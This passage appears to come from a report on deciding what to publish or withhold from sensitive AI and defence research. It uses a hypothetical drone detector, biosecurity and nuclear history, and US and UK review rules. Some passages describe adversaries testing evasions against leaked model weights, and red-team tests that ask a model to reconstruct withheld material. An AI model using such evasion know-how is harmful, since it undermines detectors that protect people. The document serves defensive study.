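| Failures | Which designs to avoid, and which drone got through | Not repeating dead ends | Publish the failed designs; embargo the missed drone type until a repair is in place |
| Timeline | Which sites have no protection, and until when | Supervising the budget | Publish the total and the final year; withhold dates for each site |
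| Staff | Whom to bribe, recruit or hack | Credit, and spotting conflicts of interest | Name the authors, but not the engineers who install the masts |

The weights are more dangerous than they look because they let attackers practice in private. As Swire pointed out, attackers learn from repeated attempts. A group testing drones against a real airport risks arrest on each flight, but with the weights it can play recordings to its own copy of the model thousands of times until one goes undetected. Kerckhoffs's principle offers little reassurance, because the laboratory can't replace a trained model as easily as a key, and a retrained model may have the same blind spots. Testers who can only submit recordings to the laboratory still get some practice, so the laboratory should limit how many each tester can submit and look for anyone who submits recordings of slightly different versions of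 the same drone.

Performance limits are the hardest component to divide because attackers and defenders want the same information. An airport manager who reads only "94%" may send the guards home on a wet night. The laboratory can warn everyone that rain reduces accuracy, since anybody could guess that, and give the figures to the operators. It can't safely describe the quiet propellers in public at all. When a qualification like this has to stay secret, the public claim should be modest enough to be true without it, for instance "94% of drones in dry-weather trials, with poor results for some types".

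Some divisions are easy only if the team makes them early. For example, recording at a test range costs little more than recording at an army base, and the team can publish the recordings. If it has already recorded everything at the base, it must either withhold the data or try to remove every clue to the location.

### The disclosure ladder

Most of these components need more options than publishing or withholding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a four-level "disclosure ladder". Navaie designed it for research claiming that AI systems are safe, where secrecy can hide a weak claim as easily as a dangerous detail, but the levels also fit the drone project.

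| Level | What the team releases | Drone project |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where lawful, the evaluation pipeline, overall results and a summary of uncertainties | Theory, test-range recordings |
| L1, public with redactions | The same kinds of material without weights, prompts or attack details that would add capability, plus a logged reason | Method without the alarm settings |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted people who will repeat the work or try to break it | Weights |
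| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now; the material once risks fall or protections exist | The missed drone type |

The aim is to separate evidence from capability. Navaie compares this to drug companies publishing trial protocols and data on adverse events but not the recipe for the drug. A reader can then judge whether the drug works without being able to make it.

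A committee of at least three people decides each restriction. Its members include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer. For claims used to justify deployment or government decisions, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes.

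The committee fills in and signs a five-part form:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is the misuse, and how much harm would it do?
3. Could redaction, aggregation or controlled access reduce the risk?
4. Which level of the ladder applies?
5. On what date, or under what condition, will the committee consider a wider release?

If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to withhold material. The committee then publishes a log entry with the level, the review date, the categories of material withheld and the signatories' names. Outsiders can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. An objection leads to a second review, and at least half of the new committee must have had no part in the original decision.

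The public log may not suit defence work, although Navaie holds that a team can publish the existence of a restriction and the basic reason for it without defeating its purpose. If the drone laboratory's log read "performance limits withheld, review in March", an adversary would learn that the detector has weaknesses worth hiding and roughly when the laboratory hopes to have dealt with them. A vaguer entry, such as "technical annex withheld", is safer but gives outsiders less to challenge.

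The levels also put two separate choices on one scale. L2 concerns who sees the material and L3 concerns when, but a team may want both, sharing weights with testers now and with everyone in three years. No level allows for permanent secrecy, though that may be the right choice for the location of every mast. Navaie's trial of the wider code applied a scoring rubric to eight published papers and found good agreement on the scores (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because the trial only tested grading papers, it gives no evidence about whether committees would restrict the right things.

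### The two-part biosecurity assessment

Biologists have had to make these decisions for longer. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a working procedure for the Meselson Center, the part of the RAND research organisation that studies biological threats. Every approved project completes two forms near the start, before there is anything to publish, and again at the end.

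Part I accompanies the research proposal and usually takes less than 30 minutes to complete. The lead researcher states whether the project is likely to create an information hazard. If the answer is no, the researcher skips the remaining hazard questions. If it is yes or maybe, the researcher describes the information, the harm it could do, who could exploit it and how severe the result could be, then proposes precautions and a plan for sharing the findings. The form also covers the benefits the world would lose if the work stopped or stayed secret. The centre's leadership decides whether to proceed, and it can call in a review board of internal and outside experts.

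Part II is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. By then the researchers should know more about what they are likely to find. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Four ask for the likelihood of various risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Others ask whether anyone could prevent, detect or trace misuse, and "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to these.

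The procedure then turns the answers into a recommendation:

1. Score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5.
2. Average each set of scores.
3. Convert the two averages into "anchored" scores, following the form's instructions.
4. Find the risk group on a five-by-five grid.
5. Read off the recommended action.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive datasets |
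| High | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2, for instance, falls into the intermediate group. The researchers complete both forms again at the end of the project, before publication. Reviewers compare the new answers with the old ones to catch unexpected hazards.

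For the drone detector, Part I would have prompted the team to record at a test range. Part II, eight weeks in, might have coincided with the first trials that showed the weakness in rain. The final assessment would have picked up the quiet propellers. This timing is the most useful feature for AI laboratories to borrow, since their reviews often start when a paper is nearly finished, long after the choices that made it hard to divide.

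The scoring transfers less well to AI research. The grid gives a single rating to a whole project, and its standard response to intermediate risk is to remove methods and data. That makes sense in biology, where a laboratory protocol may be the dangerous part. In the drone project, it would remove the training method, which helps attackers only a little, and could leave in a paragraph that openly discusses quiet propellers. An AI team would still need to assess each component separately.

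Atanda and colleagues also warn that such grids can put chances of 0.01% and 1% in the same box, although for the same harm the expected damage differs by a factor of 100. They advise more careful judgement, and perhaps direct calculation, for unlikely catastrophes. They refined the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on RAND projects, which shows that people can use the forms but not that the forms prevent misuse. One of their experts cautioned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even on a need-to-know basis. This is a problem for the "high risk" remedy, which relies on that kind of sharing.

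### How harmless pieces add up

Both procedures examine only what one project produces, but an adversary can also use everybody else's publications. Suppose the drone detector could have any of 16 designs, and an attacker needs to know which. A photograph of a mast rules out half of them. A supplier's press release, a planning notice and a job advertisement then each rule out half of those left, until one design remains. Any one of these clues alone would have left eight possibilities. This is the compilation effect, in which items that are harmless individually, because each leaves plenty of uncertainty, together reveal the design. Real clues overlap, so it usually takes more than four.

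Nobody can review every combination of components. Twelve components make 66 pairs and 4,095 possible selections of one or more, and outside documents such as planning notices add further combinations. Working backwards is more practical. The team lists the few conclusions that would really help an adversary, such as the detector's blind spots or the gaps between masts, and works out what public material would be enough to reach each one. If a planned paper would supply the last piece needed, the team changes the paper, even if the other pieces came from somebody else.

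The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known test of how far a determined reader can get with open literature. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran it from 1964 to 1967, and the National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records. The name refers to the worry that some unknown "Nth" country would follow the first four nuclear powers. Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb powerful enough to matter militarily to a small nation. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

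The three could use published literature, unclassified technical help and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that a weapons designer's reaction wouldn't reveal that they were on the right track. They chose the more difficult of the two bomb types used in 1945, partly because it was more interesting. The work took about three person-years. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", in which experts assessed the design on paper. Dobson later recalled being told that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

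Some features of the experiment make the result less alarming. The physicists were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The three could use a weapons laboratory's library and computers. Their report also listed possible security leaks they had noticed, both at the laboratory and in print, so they were not perfectly isolated from secret information. They produced a design from open literature but built nothing, and obtaining the plutonium would have been a separate and much larger obstacle. By the report's estimate, a country would have needed a 200-megawatt reactor and a processing complex with several hundred staff to make it.

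The government's handling of the report is as instructive for a publication policy as the result. Officials were allowed to say publicly that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. Everything else was secret, including the bibliography. The US Department of Energy still withholds the list of publications, although anyone with a good library could once have read each item on it. The selection is sensitive because it would save a would-be designer much of the three person-years the physicists spent finding out what mattered. American law makes nuclear design information secret from the moment someone creates it, and in other fields the government can also classify a compilation of unclassified items.

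The same problem can arise in an AI paper's related work section. Suppose the drone team publishes a thorough survey of ways to hide a drone from microphones, ranked by how well each works. Although every method comes from a published paper, the ranking might still be the most useful thing the team could give an attacker. A reviewer who clears material because "it's all on the internet already" would miss this risk.

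### What silence gives away

Withholding papers can itself reveal that a secret project exists. American physicists began to hold back fission papers in 1940. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to restart its own research, according to a 1995 article in The New York Review of Books on David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

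Flyorov was right, but his inference probably had less effect than it does in popular versions of the story. He had already written to Igor Kurchatov, his former superior, and got no reply. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter to him. The Soviet government also had better evidence. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London had passed on the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Soviet leaders did nothing with it for months, partly because German troops were advancing on Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway says that information about German work on a bomb also reached Stalin by another route. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to investigate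 a uranium bomb, but the project stayed small until after the bombing of Hiroshima.

The episode is therefore strong evidence that a specialist can correctly infer a secret project from a lack of publications, but weak evidence that the inference changed what a government did. It also doesn't show that the physicists should have kept publishing. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, had openly published a paper on how to calculate a critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He later recalled wondering whether to publish it. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, built on the paper and calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish. Flyorov learned from the later silence that a project existed, but Zeldovich and Khariton had got a usable method from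 an open paper, even though it contained only what the drone table classes as theory.

Withholding a result reveals more when few laboratories do it. Suppose 100 laboratories have each built a drone detector, and 20 of the detectors have a serious weakness. If 90% of the laboratories with a weak detector withhold its performance limits, and 10% of the others do the same, then 18 laboratories with a weak detector and 8 others withhold them. An adversary who sees a laboratory withhold its limits can then raise the estimated chance of a serious weakness from 20% to 69% (18 in 26). If every laboratory always withheld its limits, the estimate would stay at 20%.

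A rule that applies to everyone is the simplest protection. If a laboratory delays all its papers by three months, the delay of a sensitive one attracts no notice. However, developers of reliable detectors lose a chance to show that they work, and buyers have less evidence to judge them by. The rule also has to start before there is anything to hide. A laboratory that adopts blanket secrecy the week after a breakthrough signals that it has found something, as the fission physicists did when they stopped publishing. Publishing decoys to fill the gap would be misdirection, which raises other problems.

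### The sentence missing from the Smyth Report

A redaction can show readers that something has been withheld, and the standard example comes from the Smyth Report, the official American account of the atomic bomb project. The report was itself an attempt to separate what could be published from what was sensitive. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought people would soon learn the broad picture from newspapers, so he allowed an outline of which production methods had worked and concentrated on keeping the details secret. Some critics thought he should have protected the outline instead, because a country that knew which methods worked would find the details for itself. Soviet scientists did use the report when choosing between methods, as the article in The New York Review of Books notes.

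The army printed about 1,000 copies of the report in August 1945, and Princeton University Press published a tidier edition in September. The Princeton edition left out a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium. The effect was poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Groves had considered it a borderline secret. The Soviet translation was presented as following the Princeton edition, and generally did, but it included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the versions in 1948, concluded that somebody on the Soviet side had studied the report in great detail.

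The translators evidently had more than one version, and the deletion failed to keep the sentence from them. The story is often retold as proof that the deletion drew Soviet attention to the secret, but nobody has shown that the translators noticed the sentence because it had been deleted. They may have started from the August printing, or compared editions as a matter of routine. The British edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947 both kept the sentence, so a reader could have come across it without comparing editions.

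However the translators found the sentence, deleting a passage from a released text hides it only from people who never saw the first version. Anyone with both versions can find the change in minutes, and preprint servers commonly keep earlier versions available. If a drone paper is already online with a paragraph on quiet propellers, cutting the paragraph may do more harm than leaving it, because anyone who compares the two versions will be led straight to it. It is usually better to warn the operators and speed up the repair.

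### How states collect open research

The Soviet Union seems to have handled the Smyth Report as ordinary library work, acquiring the editions, translating them and circulating the result. Both the Soviet Union and China later built permanent institutes to collect, summarise and translate foreign science. Unlike a lone reader, such an institute can follow a research group for years, notice when it changes subject or stops publishing, and give a translated paper to the engineer who needs it.

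Open research also makes stolen research more useful. Beria feared that British secrets were planted, and when the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, Khariton's team still had to check everything. A published paper can make such checks easier. If a thief offers an adversary what seem to be the drone detector's weights, the adversary could use the published test recordings and scores to find out whether the file is genuine. The laboratory might reasonably release them anyway, since outsiders also need them for verification, but it should count this among the risks of publishing.

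According to Holloway, the Soviet Union had built a strong physics community in the 1920s and 1930s, so it had people who could use the intelligence and who could have made a bomb without it, though more slowly. Intelligence collection helps most where a state already has such specialists, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

Smaller groups also collect published research. Atanda and colleagues recount that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications, including articles in *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The group assembled a basic laboratory and began culturing bacteria, but it never carried out the planned attack. As in the Nth Country Experiment, readers learned much of what to do from the literature, but it helped them much less in doing it.

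### AI as a reader of fragments

The labour of assembling a scattered secret provided much of its protection. The physicists at Livermore needed three person-years to find the relevant publications, understand them and do the calculations. AI models can search, translate and summarise far faster than a team of graduates, so publishers should expect that protection to shrink. Any computer can now easily compare editions as the Soviet translators did.

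The clearest evidence that AI can reconstruct what a publisher left out comes from software, where models have traced patches back to flaws and, in Aisle's test, found a known flaw in code they were given. Both tasks suit AI unusually well because the patch or the code contains the answer and software gives quick feedback on guesses. A model that has to infer the drone detector's blind spots from a photograph and a press release has much less information, and it can't check its guesses without the weights or a real detector. Success at the software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well models would rebuild a withheld method from hints scattered over many papers.

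Before publishing, a team can test whether the public part reveals the sensitive part by giving a capable model the draft, the team's earlier papers and whatever public material an adversary would find, then asking for the withheld part. The team should run the model on its own machines, or under terms that keep the material private, because the test might otherwise leak the draft. If the model gets close, the division has failed, and repeating the test with one item removed at a time will show which item reveals the withheld part. If the model does not get close, the team learns less, because another prompt might have worked, and a model released six months later may succeed with the same documents, which nobody can withdraw by then.

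## Government review before publication

A team can't always decide alone which parts of a project to publish. Suppose the drone laboratory is at an American university and the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) funds it. Officials may then decide whether the work is secret, whether it counts as fundamental research, and whether a particular paper can be published.

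| Decision | Who makes it | Test | Time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official with written authority to classify | A reasonable expectation of damage to national security that the official can describe | Before the award; within 30 days if a researcher raises it later | An impartial official or panel, then an interagency panel |
| Fundamental research status | The contracting officer, in writing | Results that researchers ordinarily publish, and no controlled defence information | Part of negotiating the project | None in the clause |
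| Release of other contract information | The contracting officer | None in the clause | Request due 10 business days ahead; no deadline for an answer | None in the clause |
| Security and policy review | A central review office or the military body responsible for the work | Whether the text exposes secrets, alone or in combination, or conflicts with policy | Technical papers due 15 working days ahead | In writing within 60 days |

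### The 1985 rule

The basic rule is in NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. President Reagan signed this short directive in September 1985 in response to Soviet collection of American technology. Three years earlier, a National Academy of Sciences study led by former Cornell president Dale Corson had found that a great deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication were minor sources.

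Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work. The agency should consider whether to classify the work before making the award, and review its projects periodically afterwards. It may not restrict how scientists conduct or report research that it has not classified.

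This protects researchers from vague requests to withhold material. But it also limits the funder to two options, secret or open, and most components of the drone project needed something in between.

Scientists welcomed the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in the American Institute of Physics magazine *Physics Today*, called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that it contained a loophole. The text has at least two clear limits. It makes an exception for restrictions in statutes, and it defines fundamental research partly as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A sponsor who insists on approving every paper can therefore take a project outside the definition without classifying anything.

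After the attacks of September 2001, officials made more use of controls that fall between classification and open publication. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* describes the spread of new labels for unclassified material, restrictive contract clauses and visa controls. The Defense Department nevertheless kept the 1985 principle and, in a memorandum reproduced in the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, applied it to research under contract as well.

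### What officials can classify

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), allows classification only of information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific matters relating to national security or the vulnerabilities of installations. An official could probably classify the drone detector's blind spots, but not a similar discovery by hobbyists with no government connection.

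Officials are not allowed to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This rule would protect a general theory of propeller noise, though few officials would want to classify that. The rule gives the same theory much less protection in a report on defending army bases, where the connection to national security is clear.

The order also covers the compilation effect. An official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the individual items don't, and if it meets the usual test for classification. A map of every mast could qualify even if each mast is visible from a road. An outsider could still draw another map from planning notices and photographs, which classifying the first map doesn't affect.

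Several provisions would help a team that wants to divide its work. The official who classifies a document must mark which portions are secret and, where feasible, put a small secret portion in a separate addendum. The official must also set a date or event for declassification. If no earlier one is possible, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25. In principle, classification under these rules is a long embargo with controlled access.

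A researcher who unexpectedly finds something that may need classifying, such as the quiet propellers, must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. People authorised to hold classified information can challenge its classification status without retribution and appeal to an interagency panel. This procedure doesn't help outsiders, who can't see what they would be challenging, and it excludes documents that authors must submit for prepublication review under a secrecy agreement.

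### The contract clause and the review office

Even if nobody classifies the drone work, the contract may restrict its publication. *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard Department of Defense clause, forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract unless the contracting officer approves, the information is already public, or the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. The Department of Defense (2013) amended the clause to give guidance on fundamental research. The clause is part of the department's purchasing rules, so a grant would not normally include it.

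The research exception applies to a whole project, and only if the project involves no covered defence information. That category includes controlled technical information with a military or space use, even if the laboratory produced it. If one project covers both the training method and the sensitive alarm settings, the team can lose its freedom to publish the method because of the settings. The team should therefore ask for two projects before it signs, one for the publishable work and one for the alarm settings.

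Official papers on military subjects also need a security and policy review. The Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014) sets out the procedure. The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review handles, among other things, technical data that may be "militarily critical" and has no assigned audience yet. The definition of militarily critical data includes surveillance, cyberspace and computer security, so it covers much AI research. Individual parts of the department review most other material, and separate guidance covers basic research.

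The paper must be submitted in its final form, and a government representative must sign the request because a contractor can't. In practice, the university needs someone at its sponsor who wants the paper published. The sponsor's office must first check that the text would reveal nothing sensitive when combined with other public information. The instruction doesn't specify how widely to search.

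The review can end in four ways:

1. Clearance without changes.
2. Clearance with optional recommendations.
3. Clearance with binding amendments, where red brackets mark the deletions.
4. Refusal.

Reviewers offer alternative wording when they can and occasionally require an author to add something. The department's director of administration and management hears appeals.

The policy half of the review is harder to justify than the security half. Reviewers check whether a paper conflicts with established policies or programmes of the department or the wider government. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but it doesn't stop them from refusing to clear an unclassified paper for the same reason. If the drone team found that a cheaper commercial detector worked better, publication would help taxpayers but might conflict with an established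 programme.

### Distribution statements

A paper that fails to get public clearance can still circulate. The department labels each technical document with one of six distribution statements, which specify who may receive it.

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its US contractors |
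| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only people whom the controlling office, or a higher authority, approves |

The military office that controls the document chooses its distribution statement. The statement includes a date and the reason for any restriction, such as export control or the need to protect vulnerability information. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) defines controlled technical information as material that would meet the criteria for distribution statements B to F. The definition excludes information that is lawfully public.

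The scale already provides a form of controlled access, and it can keep the figures for rain out of the public paper while still letting soldiers receive them. But its categories are based on government contracts rather than on who needs to know about a danger. A civilian airport run by a city would probably fit none of statements B to E unless it held a suitable contract, so its manager might depend on the detector without being allowed to read how often it fails.

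### Export controls

Researchers publishing unclassified work may also need to consider export controls. Sending controlled technical information abroad counts as an export, and showing it to a foreign student in the United States can count as one too. The Commerce Department controls goods and information with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls weapons technology. Both sets of rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, but under different conditions.

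NSDD-189 doesn't mention export controls, although a 2001 handout from COGR, an association of research universities, described it as excluding university-based fundamental research from them. To qualify for the exclusion, researchers have to meet the conditions in the export regulations, which generally require that they have not accepted restrictions on publishing. A laboratory that gives its sponsor a veto over papers can therefore lose the exclusion, and might then need a licence before a foreign student can join the project.

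The author usually makes the first judgement and takes the legal risk. An author who is unsure whether the State Department's weapons rules apply can ask the department for a ruling. If there is no ruling after 45 days, the author can ask for faster handling. The author can later ask a deputy assistant secretary to reconsider the ruling.

The exclusions cover information and certain software, but they don't let a team ship the drone detector itself. The rules for model weights have been unsettled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a rule that controlled the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. In May it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

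On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid breaching the order. RUSI reports that the dispute involved a perceived flaw in the model's safeguards.

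### More scrutiny of partners in 2025 and 2026

Many recent changes for defence-funded universities concern researchers' foreign ties and leave the rules on what researchers may publish largely unchanged. The 2026 purchasing overhaul kept the disclosure clause, which is used in contracts that may generate unclassified information unsuitable for public release, but moved the instruction for using it to a new part of the rulebook.

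The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced a January 2026 memorandum that bars fundamental research awards to companies on a list of Chinese military companies. The memorandum also ordered more spot checks, a shared database of risk reviews and, where feasible, automated monitoring. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) explains that on 9 March the department issued new factors for officials to use when reviewing proposals selected for possible funding.

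In August the Pentagon went further and ordered 30 academic institutions to audit their research and financial ties to foreign entities by the end of the month or risk losing eligibility for funding (Sampson, 2026, *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions*). By October institutions were cutting ties to comply, according to Peck (2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

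The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), also from August, says American research "remains open". That may be true of journals, but a university can keep its publication rules and still lose foreign co-authors who would have checked the work before publication. These measures make more sense for preventing laboratory theft and conflicts of interest than for keeping published findings from foreign governments, which can read an open paper without a partner on the project.

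### The British approach

British defence research has no general presumption of openness like the one in NSDD-189. Members of the armed forces and Ministry of Defence officials need permission to publish on defence matters, and contractors must follow the confidentiality terms of their contracts. A separate ministry procedure, Form 680, applies when material marked Official-Sensitive or higher is to be released to foreign recipients.

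Publishing without these permissions can be a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a Crown servant or government contractor commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure about defence without lawful authority, and the Act's definition of defence includes research on military equipment. The accused can argue that they had no reasonable cause to expect damage, but the Act provides no public interest defence. Newspaper editors, by contrast, can consult a joint committee of officials and media representatives, whose advice is not binding.

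British export rules exempt public information and "basic scientific research", which they define as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily at a practical objective. Research on a drone detector would be unlikely to qualify. The American definition of fundamental research includes applied work, so a similar American project would be more likely to qualify.

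### Powers over private work

The classification order applies only to information connected to the government, but older American laws also cover information without that connection. The Atomic Energy Act treats data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as secret until the government releases it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify it. The Act's wording could cover a design produced by a private company's AI model, although the courts have never settled how far the government can restrict a citizen's independent work.

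In 1979, the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance. Morland had worked out the bomb's main principle from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that even material from open sources could become secret once he had put it together correctly. A federal judge blocked publication in March.

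In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the appeals court never ruled on the constitutional question, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The injunction had delayed it by more than six months, but a lawsuit of this kind is also a very public existence disclosure. Every reader, including foreign weapons designers, could learn from this one that the government thought an amateur's account was close enough to the truth to suppress.

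Under patent law, defence agencies can inspect patent applications, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, but that total includes old orders that agencies keep renewing, so it is a poor measure of how much new research the orders suppress.

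George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device in 1978. The government withdrew it after protests. By then university researchers were publishing new methods of cryptography, a subject that the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had to itself. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a way to see their papers before publication. The American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which included academics and an NSA lawyer.

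In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes or a delay, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Authors could still publish against the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints would hold back work that businesses and citizens needed to protect their data.

Breit's wartime scheme for physics papers and the 1980s scheme for cryptography papers were both voluntary, but the cryptographers worked in peacetime, had many places to publish and had growing commercial reasons to do so. Voluntary review can catch an author's honest mistake, but it will not stop an author who disagrees with the reviewers or a foreign team that doesn't know about them. The cryptography scheme faded as civilian cryptography grew, although the NSA made new proposals on cryptography research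 in 2026.

### Should military AI research be open?

Some defence researchers have argued for much less control. In *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*, Léveillé (2019), drawing on nearly a decade of building AI for military programmes, recommended that the Pentagon release algorithms and data but keep its intended uses secret.

The argument for publishing depends on the best teams performing about equally well. In the 2017 round of ImageNet, a public contest in recognising objects in pictures, 29 of 38 entries were more than 95% accurate. In a contest to fool image classifiers, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%. If a secret military team is unlikely to do much better than the public field, an adversary who obtains its algorithm gains little. Publishing also brings the military recruits, free criticism and outsiders' attempts to break its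 systems.

Léveillé accepted that military data differ from public data. The Pentagon could withhold some of its data for testing, or release a slightly altered version. An adversary would still have to adapt the algorithm to its own hardware and tactics. Léveillé also proposed checking the assumption by tracking benchmarks and running contests. He made an exception for cases where the government is far ahead of the public field.

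The 2019 case relied on a public research community that led the field and shared its results. By 2026 the strongest companies were keeping many of their methods, and sometimes their best models, secret. Downloadable models were still only months behind theirs on cybersecurity tasks. This partly supports Léveillé, because keeping a general method secret may not delay others for long. But contest entrants train on the same pictures and aim for the same score, so their similar results are weak evidence about the gap between two armies with different data.

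Hiding the intended use is also hard, because a dataset of people photographed from high above, at low resolution and at night, suggests aerial surveillance to anyone who looks at it. The military could release the learning method without the pictures, but it would then lose most of the outside help that Léveillé hoped to attract to military problems.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made a different choice about what to make public from its air combat programme. In August 2020 it streamed a simulated contest in which an AI pilot from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. Lockheed Martin researchers later published the design of their AI pilot, which had finished second. The simulated pilots received perfect information about their opponent's position, so the result was a poor guide to real combat.

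The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16. In April 2024 officials announced that AI had flown it in close-range practice fights against a crewed F-16 the previous September. They disclosed 21 test flights, more than 100,000 lines of software changes and passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour, but would not say who had won.

DARPA publicized the intended use, which Léveillé wanted to hide, and withheld the result. The published facts are good evidence that the team could change flight software quickly and keep the aircraft safe, but almost no evidence that the AI fights well. A legislator deciding whether to pay for AI fighters would need a classified briefing to learn the score.

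### Delay and overclassification

The formal delays are modest, since fifteen working days is three weeks and a conference may take months to review the same paper. But the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review can take longer if a paper is complex or needs another agency's opinion, and authors can't predict when that will happen. The office warns that reviews of book-length manuscripts are taking several months because submissions have increased. By one count in R&D World (2026), frontier AI companies released new models at a median interval of 49 days in 2026, so a paper on testing the latest model could be out of date before a slow review ends.

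Overclassification is harder to measure because outsiders can't inspect the classified material. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 2001 attacks, estimated that three-quarters of the classified material he saw should not have been secret. That was one reader's impression of one subject, but officials also have an incentive to overclassify. They may face an inquiry if they release something harmful, but rarely face consequences for withholding something harmless.

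Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need to, but the rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The 2026 strategy includes a commitment to roll back overclassification that keeps experts from contributing to security work, but sets no target. A simple remedy would be to record how often reviewers withhold material and how often appeals succeed. A review office could publish those totals without revealing what was in the papers.

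### A threshold that outsiders can't see

The department's rules for reviewing papers are public, so researchers can look up the deadline, the possible outcomes and who hears appeals. The government has kept much more of this information secret for its newest system, which reviews AI models before release.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models would give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form, with the NSA administering the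 benchmarks.

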